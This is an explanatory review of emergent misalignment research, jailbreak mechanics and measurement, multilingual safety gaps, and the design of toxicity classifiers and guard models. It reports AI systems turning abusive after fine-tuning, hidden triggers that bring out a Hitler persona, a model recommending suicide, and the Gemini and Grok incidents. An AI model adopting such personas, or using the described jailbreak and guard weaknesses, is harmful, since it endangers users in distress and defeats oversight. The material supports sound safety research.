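*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One had secure code. The other had the same flawed code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so flawed code can't be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from what an answer implies about the assistant's intentions. Hiding a flaw in a stranger's program suggests malice, unlike writing one at a teacher's request.

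Training data other than code can also produce the effect. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) produced it with bad advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight questions were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, at most one answer in 240 was misaligned.

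A misalignment rate covers much more than toxicity, since a calm plan for a bank robbery counts too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore measured eight behaviours separately, one of which was abusive and toxic content. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. If r is how often a model shows a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it does afterwards, their score is

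Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

For example, a rise from 10% to 40% gives a score of 0.33, because the behaviour increased by 30 of the 90 percentage points possible. Averaged over the datasets, the score for abusive content was 0.64 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B and between 0.16 and 0.19 for four smaller models. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.05 and zero.

There is little evidence that newer models are immune. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the researchers suspect that LoRA leaves much of it unchanged. Ministral's high score may be partly due to a general loss of ability. The study also shows that a short test can easily miss the problem. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions but increased discrimination by 0.18.

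Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples and saw misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Hopefully, a company would notice a dataset that poor before accidentally training on it. The known cases of emergent misalignment from fine-tuning also involve training on text written by AI models. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written data instead, including real insecure code, they saw some hostile replies after only five to ten training steps, but these appeared alongside garbled ones, and harmless human data had nearly the same effect as bad human data. The researchers think this is a separate problem, related to training a model on text unlike its own.

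### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the bad fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they increased the activity of each of these features in the original model to see which ones produced misaligned answers.

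Ten features stood out, and the researchers named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". In web text it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and in chat logs it activated on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Increasing its activation made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

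The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a feature the model already has. A model trained on many novels and forum posts has features for characters who give bad advice. Fine-tuning changes the model in whatever way lowers its loss on the new examples, and strengthening one of these features does this by making all 6,000 bad answers more probable at once. But the same feature also affects answers on every other subject, so the model starts to talk like that character in general.

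Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. Increasing a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had. Fine-tuning on bad advice also reduced the activity of features for refusals, empathetic language and responses to a crisis. That reduction could be serious for a user in distress, but the misalignment rate doesn't measure it.

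The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varies a lot between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the bad fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will become misaligned.

### What reverses the effect

Emergent misalignment seems easy to undo at first. When Wang and colleagues further trained a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, just 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using the same amount of good health advice instead lowered it to 0.5%, even though the insecure code had nothing to do with health.

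One reason for caution comes from *An Emergent Mirage*, in which Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. They reproduced the misalignment, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers in the training data.

The second reason is that a model may seem repaired but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 22% when the instructions asked for each answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code. In another experiment, they mixed poisonous fish recipes with harmless recipes for other food. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 9%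 of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good examples after the bad ones worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 good conversations, the rate with the Python instruction was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. An operator who fine-tunes a model should therefore test it with the instructions and formats the product will use, as well as with a standard set of questions.

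### Instructions and context that bring out a character

Instructions can also push a model into an abusive character without further training. Even after post-training, a model tends to match the text it is continuing, so a prompt that suggests a rude speaker makes rude replies more likely. Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. Vetter and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a few narrow bad examples in the context produced broad misalignment.

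An instruction that is safe with one model can be unsafe with another. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with inoculation prompting, which is meant to prevent emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, but put an instruction to be evil before every example, so that the model would connect the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it. The trained model did behave much better without any instructions, but telling it to be truthful or honest, which ought to be harmless, brought back misaligned answers. An instruction to tell it like it is, not worry about offending the politically correct, and match the tone of "the post" produced an especially high rate of them. None of these instructions had that effect on the original GPT-4.1.

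They also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, hidden among about 3,000 harmless ones, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Given that instruction and the answer format used in training, the model nearly always gave its name as Hitler. Some versions also did so when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character, presumably because the familiar words mattered more than their meaning. The results varied greatly between training runs, so they show only that this can happen.

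### Gemini, November 2024

In November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die while he was asking it about the problems that older people face. Google told CBS News (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*) that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this response had violated its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. The student's family objected to the word "non-sensical", which poorly describes a coherent message addressed to the student.

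In its statement, Google confirmed that Gemini produced the message and that its safety filters did not stop it. It did not give a technical cause or mention training data, a fine-tuning error or anything unusual in the student's messages. It promised "action" but did not say what it changed.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, collected posts from other users who tried to reproduce the behaviour by continuing the student's shared conversation and received more harmful drafts. One reported that this happened often when the message ended with an extra space. If true, this would suggest that small changes in the input mattered. But the conversation already contained the hostile message, which made further hostility more likely, so their results are little evidence of why the first message appeared.

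### Grok, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic comments, some of which praised Hitler. xAI first said that it was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok publishes it, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

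xAI and its owner, Musk, then gave several explanations. On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been too willing to comply with users' prompts. xAI later said that an update late on July 7 had accidentally added old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, and that the update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions. On July 12, however, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's political extremes through its instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative, a technology news site.

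While the story was still developing, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought that xAI had probably started using its next model, Grok 4, before its official launch. Ringer said in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* that a real fix would probably require retraining. Ringer's explanation was a conjecture, and xAI's later account points to the instructions instead.

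The posts are beyond dispute, and xAI is in a good position to know what it changed on July 7, but the explanation rests on the company's word. It is also incomplete, because the same instructions might have had no effect on a different model. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the "tell it like it is" instruction set off the behaviour only in a model whose training had made it susceptible. If Grok was similar, xAI's account and Musk's complaint about the underlying model could both be right. Nobody outside xAI can check this without the model and its training data.

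### A better-documented case

OpenAI found a more informative example in an internal model, which Wang and colleagues describe in an appendix. The model was a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions. ChatGPT users never saw it. On the 44 test prompts, 7% of its answers were misaligned. In about half of these, the user had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life, and the model recommended suicide and explained how.

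The researchers then fine-tuned this model on ordinary human-written answers. Its misalignment rate rose to as much as three times the original level, mostly because it gave more replies of the same few kinds. Fine-tuning it on good examples written by an AI model lowered the rate or left it about the same.

In this case, the investigators knew how the model had been trained, and they could ask it the same question many times and compare versions of it. They concluded that training it to comply with dangerous requests had probably taught it to give dangerous answers unprompted. They did not determine why harmless data made the problem worse, or whether other models would react the same way.

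### Tracing an output to its training data

To say that a set of documents D was responsible for a reply is to make a claim about a model that does not exist, the one trained without D:

effect of D = P(reply | prompt, trained with D) − P(reply | prompt, trained without D).

A single incident doesn't reveal either probability, since the reply could have had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing. Anyone with access to the same model, instructions and conversation can estimate the first probability by generating the reply many times. Estimating the second requires training another model. This is affordable when the fine-tuning dataset has a few thousand examples, which is why the experiments on emergent misalignment can identify a cause with some confidence. Repeating pretraining is far more expensive.

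If a model learned to write abuse from thousands of similar forum threads in its pretraining data, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. A search for text resembling the bad reply will probably find plenty, but that does not show that any of it contributed to the reply.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace features, rather than individual replies, back to pretraining data. They took 23 features that could cause misalignment and ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated them. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Many were not harmful in themselves. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the team used a public corpus instead and does not know whether the models were trained on these documents.

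They then tested whether such documents could produce misalignment. Fine-tuning on human-written documents, tidied up and presented as answers to questions, never made more than 4.6% of answers misaligned, though it often made many more incoherent. The researchers also had an AI model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. After fine-tuning on these, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on randomly chosen documents. The subject matter therefore contributed to the misalignment, but so did the format or the AI-written style.

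This method can identify the kind of text that a harmful feature responds to, which might help a developer decide what to filter or label, but it cannot show that the model learned the feature from that text. Showing that would require comparing models pretrained with and without those documents, which the team could not afford.

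## Why jailbreaks succeed and what they produce

A jailbreak changes a model's input but not its weights, so it succeeds when safety training has not taught the model to refuse that input. Several features of the training explain why such inputs exist.

### Weak points in safety training

Post-training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak can make them conflict by surrounding a harmful request with instructions the model would normally follow. Developers could train the model to refuse more often, but it would then refuse more harmless requests too, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Better training can ease this trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the company's earlier models and refused harmless ones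 less often.

Refusal training also covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do. A model learns to read many languages, computer code and bad spelling in pretraining, but its examples of refusals come from a much narrower range. Dan and colleagues note that human preference data comes mostly from a few high-resource languages. They also cite multilingual tests in which models became much more vulnerable as conversations grew longer, so tests with single English messages greatly understated the risk. A model can refuse in an unfamiliar situation only if its refusal training generalises to it. To test this generalisation in Astra, OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them written by an attacker model that had not supplied any training data.

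Refusal may depend heavily on the first few words of a reply, since a reply that starts by agreeing will usually go on to answer. Roughly,

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant opening) × P(continuing to comply | compliant opening).

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting a harmful reply and a 95% chance of continuing one it has started. It then gives a harmful reply about once in a thousand attempts. If a jailbreak raises only the chance of starting, to 50%, harmful replies become almost as common as safe ones. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests had often weakened just before the reply. It also fits the success of Li, Tang and colleagues' attackers, who controlled only one opening word. Developers can lower the chance of continuing by training a model to stop partway through a bad reply.

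Post-training also suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Fine-tuning on harmless examples brought back harmful answers in some of Cao and colleagues' models. The models learned nothing harmful from these examples, so they must already have had the ability.

Models seem to use the same mechanism to refuse different kinds of harmful requests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, graded 1.9 million replies from commercial models and found that models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others too. They also cite research showing that a single direction in models' internal activity largely controls refusal. A jailbreak that weakens refusal in general could produce abuse as easily as instructions for self-harm. But the evidence for a single mechanism was only borderline on their second set of prompts.

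### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually summarise a jailbreak test as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful requests for which the attack succeeded / harmful requests tested.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. The rate is the share of goals achieved rather than of attacks that succeed, and a tester may make hundreds of attempts at each goal.

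One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for a rival. The team had generated 392 replies to each request for its own method and kept the one that looked most harmful, but had generated only one reply for the rival. Even if each reply has only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

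Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, using 100 requests and 49 settings for how the software picks tokens. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 replies was harmful, the rate increased with randomness. More randomness made many of the risky requests less likely to succeed, but gave others a small chance instead of almost none. If one request gets a harmful reply 40% of the time and another never does, the average is 20%, and 49 attempts at each will almost certainly succeed on only the first. If both have a 20% chance, the average is the same, but 49 attempts at each will almost certainly succeed on both.

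Repeating an undisguised request many times can work nearly as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Researchers sent 160 such requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, and got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best method succeeded on this model for 88% of requests with about 50 attempts at each, while undisguised requests succeeded 31% of the time with a single attempt. The two studies didn't use identical judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Llama 2 is also an old model.

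An operator should think about how many attempts its users will make. Someone who can regenerate an answer indefinitely may eventually get a harmful one from a model that looks safe in a single-attempt test. The rate of harmful answers on a single attempt is more relevant for a person in crisis who asks once.

The judge also affects the result. Usually it is another model, and it makes the same kinds of mistakes as any classifier. If α is the true success rate, then with one attempt per request the expected measured rate is

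recall × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α).

Suppose two models both give harmful replies 50% of the time. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both models, but the second looks much less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case in which automated judges often marked a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

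False positives matter even more when a model almost always refuses. With a true rate of 1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the measured rate is almost 6%.

Finally, the success rate depends on which requests the testers choose and how they define each category of harm. In the study of 17 methods, the adult content category included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without doing anything wrong. The same study reported a success rate above 80% for forbidden political activities on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. People also disagree about what counts as hate speech, so a single success rate for "harmful content" can combine fairly clear violations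 with disputed ones.

### Results from 2026

Developers publish safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, has separate results for hate and self-harm but none for harassment. The table gives the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies. Sol and Luna are two versions of GPT-5.6.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
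|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, difficult prompts | 100 | 96.5 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| Self-harm, difficult prompts | 84.4 | 93.7 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Self-harm, simulated long conversations | 83.9 | 96.7 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| Self-harm, standards for under-18s | 95.8 | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.7 |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran them without the output filters that act as a second defence in its products. The failure rates are therefore much higher than users should expect in normal use, and are not attack success rates in the usual sense. The hate scores are also probably less precise than they seem. They are consistent with a set of just 57 prompts, in which case Sol and the June model differ by a single reply.

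The drop in the third row is harder to dismiss. In this test, a realistic but adversarial simulated user reacts to what the model writes, and a grader checks every reply. The share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with Sol, which OpenAI calls a statistically significant change. OpenAI saw no such increase in its tests with real users and says it will investigate the difference. The single-reply results don't show this problem, so an operator whose users have long personal conversations shouldn't rely on them.

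Harassment scores come from an older source, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 version of GPT-5. The model scored 71% on threatening harassment, 79% on threatening hate, 85% on non-violent hate and 93% on expressions of self-harm intent. OpenAI has since changed its tests, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table. They suggest that the model was weaker on threats, which a combined score would hide.

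OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports that scores on synthetic spoken prompts improved between the old voice model and the new one, from 72% to 98% for self-harm and from 87% to 100% for hate.

OpenAI reports deliberate jailbreaks separately. For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, it used automated attackers that adapt over several turns and measured how often each model gave no harmful reply within a given number of attempts. If the attacker has 100 attempts, one harmful reply counts as a failure, so a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies would make a perfect model fail about 63% of the time. GPT-5.6 did about as well as its recent predecessors. Astra did better, even though these attackers were quite different from those used in its training. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, so high refusal rates on it are not direct evidence about hate or self-harm.

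Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model, responded somewhat worse than before when users discussed suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with most of this by changing the instructions the model receives on claude.ai, its own website. Operators who give the model their own instructions would not automatically get that fix. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless replies to single harmful requests, but says that answers in some harm-reduction contexts were too long and detailed.

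Independent evidence on self-harm is more mixed. In 2025, Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca tested self-harm requests on six widely available models and found that their safeguards did not work reliably. In Zhang and colleagues' much larger test, 94.6% of replies about self-harm were safe, compared with 91.5% for bullying and harassment and 89.1% for hate speech and offensive language. Most of the models in that test were smaller and cheaper, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so stronger models could well do better.

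### The older view of low-resource languages

Several papers from 2023 and 2024, including *Low-resource languages jailbreak GPT-4*, reported that models gave harmful answers more often in languages with little training data. The team that built MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, found the same pattern in 2024. Dan and colleagues describe a test with 425,000 openings in 17 languages, in which models tended to write more toxic continuations in languages with fewer resources.

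This fits the idea that refusal training covers too little. A model may learn enough Swahili in pretraining to answer a question but be trained on few Swahili refusals in post-training. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which such training often improved safety more in high-resource languages than in others.

### The 2026 study of 61 configurations

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail's 315 requests, each in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million replies. The examples printed in the paper are plain questions, so the study mostly measures how well models refuse harmful requests that involve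 no elaborate manipulation.

GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply was safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300, its verdicts matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time. Some models' failure rates still depended on the judge. GPT-4o mini's rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Claude was the judge.

A higher failure rate in Javanese could mean that a model is less safe in Javanese, that the language makes every request harder to handle, or that a few requests changed in translation. To separate these causes, the researchers adapted item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. For model j, request i and language L,

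P(safe reply) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

- θⱼ is the model's general robustness, and δⱼL is how much this differs in language L.
- βᵢ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γL is the difficulty that the language adds to every request.
- τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language.
- αᵢ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

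In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. For a model with a robustness of 2, a request with a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1, the chance of a safe reply in English is σ(2), or 88%. If another language adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every request, the chance drops to 82%. If the request also has a gap of 1 in that language, it drops to 62%.

The data alone are not enough to separate the difficulty of a language from the difficulty of individual requests. The researchers therefore picked 40 requests that behaved similarly in all ten languages and used them to fix the scale. They also assumed that most gaps for individual requests are close to zero. In simulations designed to resemble the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the requests chosen by their method did not behave the same across languages. Still, the fitted model predicted results for a language it had not seen fairly well (AUC 0.875), while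 predictors based on average rates for each language did no better than guessing.

Most surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed more often in English than in any other language, including the low-resource ones. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap was largest for the Grok versions that do not reason before answering (35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali).

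Poor comprehension of the other languages seems to explain little of the difference in Grok's results. The researchers found signs of it in about 4% of replies in Javanese and fewer elsewhere, and correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. They also read 300 pairs of requests and replies, and found that Grok gave detailed help in English where it gave a short refusal in the low-resource language.

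The number 22 makes the result look broader than it is, because configurations of the same model behave alike. With one configuration per model, English was the worst language for 6 of 16 models, and four of those six were versions of Grok. English also had the highest average failure rate across all configurations, but more than a quarter of those configurations were Grok, which failed far more often than the rest.

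The researchers repeated the test on 53 configurations with a different set of requests, XSafety. Again 22 were least safe in English, but they included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok. So the reversal also occurs outside MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the requests. Nobody knows the cause. Requests written in English may lose some of their force in translation, though the researchers think this is unlikely because XSafety was translated differently from MultiJail. Developers may also have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

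The older findings still hold to some extent. GPT models often had their highest failure rates on MultiJail in Swahili or Javanese. The share of requests with an unusually large gap was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The same request was also more likely to get both safe and unsafe answers over ten attempts in low-resource languages. As in the Llama 2 experiment, this inconsistency could make a language riskier when a user keeps trying, even if its average failure rate is no higher.

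Some of the apparent gaps come from mistranslated requests. A request about stealing a car was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming one up, which models would have little reason to refuse. Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with large gaps, and 12 of these referred to something foreign to speakers of the language or seemed less threatening in it. Self-harm accounted for only three of the 100 largest gaps, while theft accounted for 18.

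A user can therefore get weaker protection just by writing in their own language, which may be Swahili with many GPT models or English with Grok. An operator can find out whether this affects its customers only by testing its chosen model in their languages, and the classifiers it might use to judge the replies also vary in accuracy between languages.

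## How toxicity classifiers and guard models work

Detectors of harmful text range from lists of forbidden words to language models with billions of parameters. They differ mainly in how much context they use and in who decides what counts as harmful.

### Word lists

Software compares each word of a text with a list of banned words and flags the text if any match. This takes very little computation, and an operator can see exactly why a text was flagged. But the software ignores the rest of the sentence. If the list includes "shoot", it will flag a photographer confirming a booking. It will also miss threats made up of ordinary words, such as "I know where you park".

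More advanced detectors can make the same mistake if they learn to rely on keywords. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a guard model for prompts, notes that the vocabulary of self-harm, weapons and extremism also appears in journalism, education and victim support.

### Encoder classifiers and hosted services

An encoder classifier uses the whole text. It splits the text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through many layers. In each layer, the numbers for one token change according to the tokens before and after it, so "sick" ends up with different numbers in "that trick was sick" and "you make me sick". The classifier then condenses the text into a single list of numbers, h, and calculates a score for each category k:

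scoreₖ = σ(wₖ · h + bₖ).

Here σ is the function from the model of language difficulty above. It turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The values wₖ and bₖ are learned in training. People first label many thousands of comments, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match their labels as closely as possible. Each category has its own score, so one comment can count as both an insult and a threat.

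Detoxify, an open-source classifier, works this way. Perspective API is broadly similar, but Google runs it and returns only the scores.

OpenAI's moderation service is also hosted. An operator sends it text and gets back a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of a fixed set of categories. The operator can ignore the flags and set its own thresholds on the scores, but it can't add or redefine categories.

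*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng et al., 2025) tested both hosted services on responses written by language models. Perspective API missed 40% of the harmful responses and flagged 10% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's service missed 47% of the harmful responses but flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless ones. These results are poor given that some of the labels came from a majority vote among three detectors, including these two. Nearly all the harmful responses answered harmful requests, so many of them presumably gave dangerous help in civil language, and Perspective API was not built to detect such help.

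### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that classifies conversations by generating text. Its input contains the conversation, a safety policy and instructions about the format of the answer. Its output is usually a few words, such as "unsafe" followed by a category. Because the model assigns probabilities to the words it could generate, an operator who wants a score can compare the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe".

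*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built a guard model. The team collected 1.19 million labelled examples, many of them written by other models. Chat models rarely write harmful answers after safety training, so the team used base models to generate many of these. It also paired similar prompts that had opposite labels, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

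Qwen3Guard classifies text as safe, unsafe or controversial. To find controversial examples for training, its developers trained a strict and a lenient version of the guard on differently balanced data, then selected the texts that the two versions labeled differently. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

This choice can matter more than the size of the model. On a set of prompts called Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode (on a scale of 0 to 100, as in the rest of this section). On a set from OpenAI, it had 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The better mode changed because the people who labelled the two sets had different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

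Although the policy is part of the input, many guards can't follow a new one. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists Meta's Llama Guard models and Qwen3Guard as not supporting user-defined categories, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does. A guard always trained on the same categories can learn to associate certain content with a label, regardless of the policy it is given.

*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, deals with this by training on the same content under different policies. If a rule gains an exemption, the correct label may change from unsafe to safe. The guard can check the rules one by one and return both a verdict and the rule that the text breaks. A shoe shop could then forbid its chatbot to give medical advice about feet without retraining any model. In Ant Group's own test with changing rules, the guard was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for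 a general-purpose model, but it still made enough errors to need careful testing.

Some guards generate written reasoning before they give a verdict. In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed one with 8 billion parameters at 792 milliseconds per text, compared with 64 for a Qwen3Guard of the same size. The slower guard was no better at judging responses (F1 of 81.0 against 81.3). Their own guard, which reasons through its internal activity without generating text, took 57 milliseconds and scored 81.6. Written reasons can still help a person review a decision, but the guard can produce them afterwards, on request.

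### Judging a prompt and judging a response

When a user asks a chatbot for a method of self-harm, the chatbot might refuse, offer the number of a crisis line or answer the question. A guard model that checks only the prompt can't distinguish these outcomes, so it estimates the risk from signs of a dangerous topic or intention. A guard model that checks responses should assess what the reply provides.

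*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts a response as harmful only if it gives usable information that materially helps with the harmful request. Refusals, corrections and broad discussion count as safe, but usable instructions count as harmful even if they come with a warning. This rule works well for instructions, but it would miss abuse and encouragement, which can hurt someone without giving them any information.

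A harmless prompt can also get a harmful reply, as OpenAI found with its internal "helpful-only" model. A prompt guard cannot catch such a reply. A response guard checks the reply but still needs the prompt as input, because "yes, use twice as much" could be about flour or medication.

A guard may also learn from its training data to recognise the wording of a refusal instead of checking the content. This can happen because, when developers collect responses from well-behaved models, the safe replies to harmful prompts tend to be refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that this weakness was widespread in guards from six families and generally worse in smaller guards.

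### Probes on a model's own activity

The detectors above repeat much work because the chatbot's model has already processed the same text. A probe like the one Cao and colleagues used avoids this by reading that model's internal activity.

*PGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, adds a probe to a chat model without changing the model itself. If hₜ,ₗ is the activity of layer l at token t, the probe first calculates a weighted average over several layers:

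xₜ = Σₗ gₜ,ₗ hₜ,ₗ.

The weights g add up to 1. They can change from one token to the next because the most useful signal does not always appear in the same layer. The probe then turns xₜ into a probability for each category of harm and flags the token if any probability reaches the threshold for its category. Alibaba set the thresholds on data kept separate from the test sets.

The simplest version scores each token separately. Others keep a running summary of the earlier tokens, which helps because a sentence can become harmful gradually. With one 9-billion-parameter chat model, adding this summary raised the average F1 on eight sets of responses from 79.5 to 86.0. Qwen3Guard, which runs as a separate model, scored 86.6.

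The main advantage of probes is their low overhead. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the probe slowed output by about 2% at most, while using a second large model as a guard can raise the total cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times the original. But the probes wrongly flagged 4–7% of harmless responses about sensitive subjects, depending on the version, compared with 1.6% for Qwen3Guard. An operator could have a slower guard recheck flagged responses, though this wouldn't catch anything the probe missed. Only a company that runs the model can install a probe, because a business that buys replies from a provider has no access to the model's internal activity.

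### Streaming guards

If an application that streams its replies waits to check the finished text before showing any of it, the user sees an empty window in the meantime.

One option is to run an ordinary guard repeatedly on the unfinished reply. The Qwen team simulated this with a check after every 32 tokens. For a reply of 320 tokens, the guard processes 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens, more than five times the length of the reply, and the ratio grows as replies get longer. The guard is also less accurate on unfinished replies because it was trained on complete texts. In Li, Sheng and colleagues' tests, an encoder classifier flagged 3.1% of harmless responses when it checked them whole and 9.3% when it checked them partway through.

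A streaming guard instead scores each token as it arrives. It keeps its earlier calculations, so it processes each token only once. Training it is hard because most datasets label a response as harmful without marking where the harm begins. Li, Sheng and colleagues had a language model find the harmful sentences, then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in them as harmful. The Qwen team cut off each harmful response after every token and had several models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and a judge model also classified the text up to that token as unsafe, the team treated that token as the start of the harm. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from labels for whole responses and refines its estimate of where the harm begins during training.

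A streaming guard also needs a rule for when to stop the reply. Li, Sheng and colleagues stop it once k tokens have scored as harmful. A larger k reduces false alarms but misses more harmful replies. Qwen3Guard's streaming version requires two flagged tokens in a row. The Qwen team tested it on 813 responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, and the first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time.

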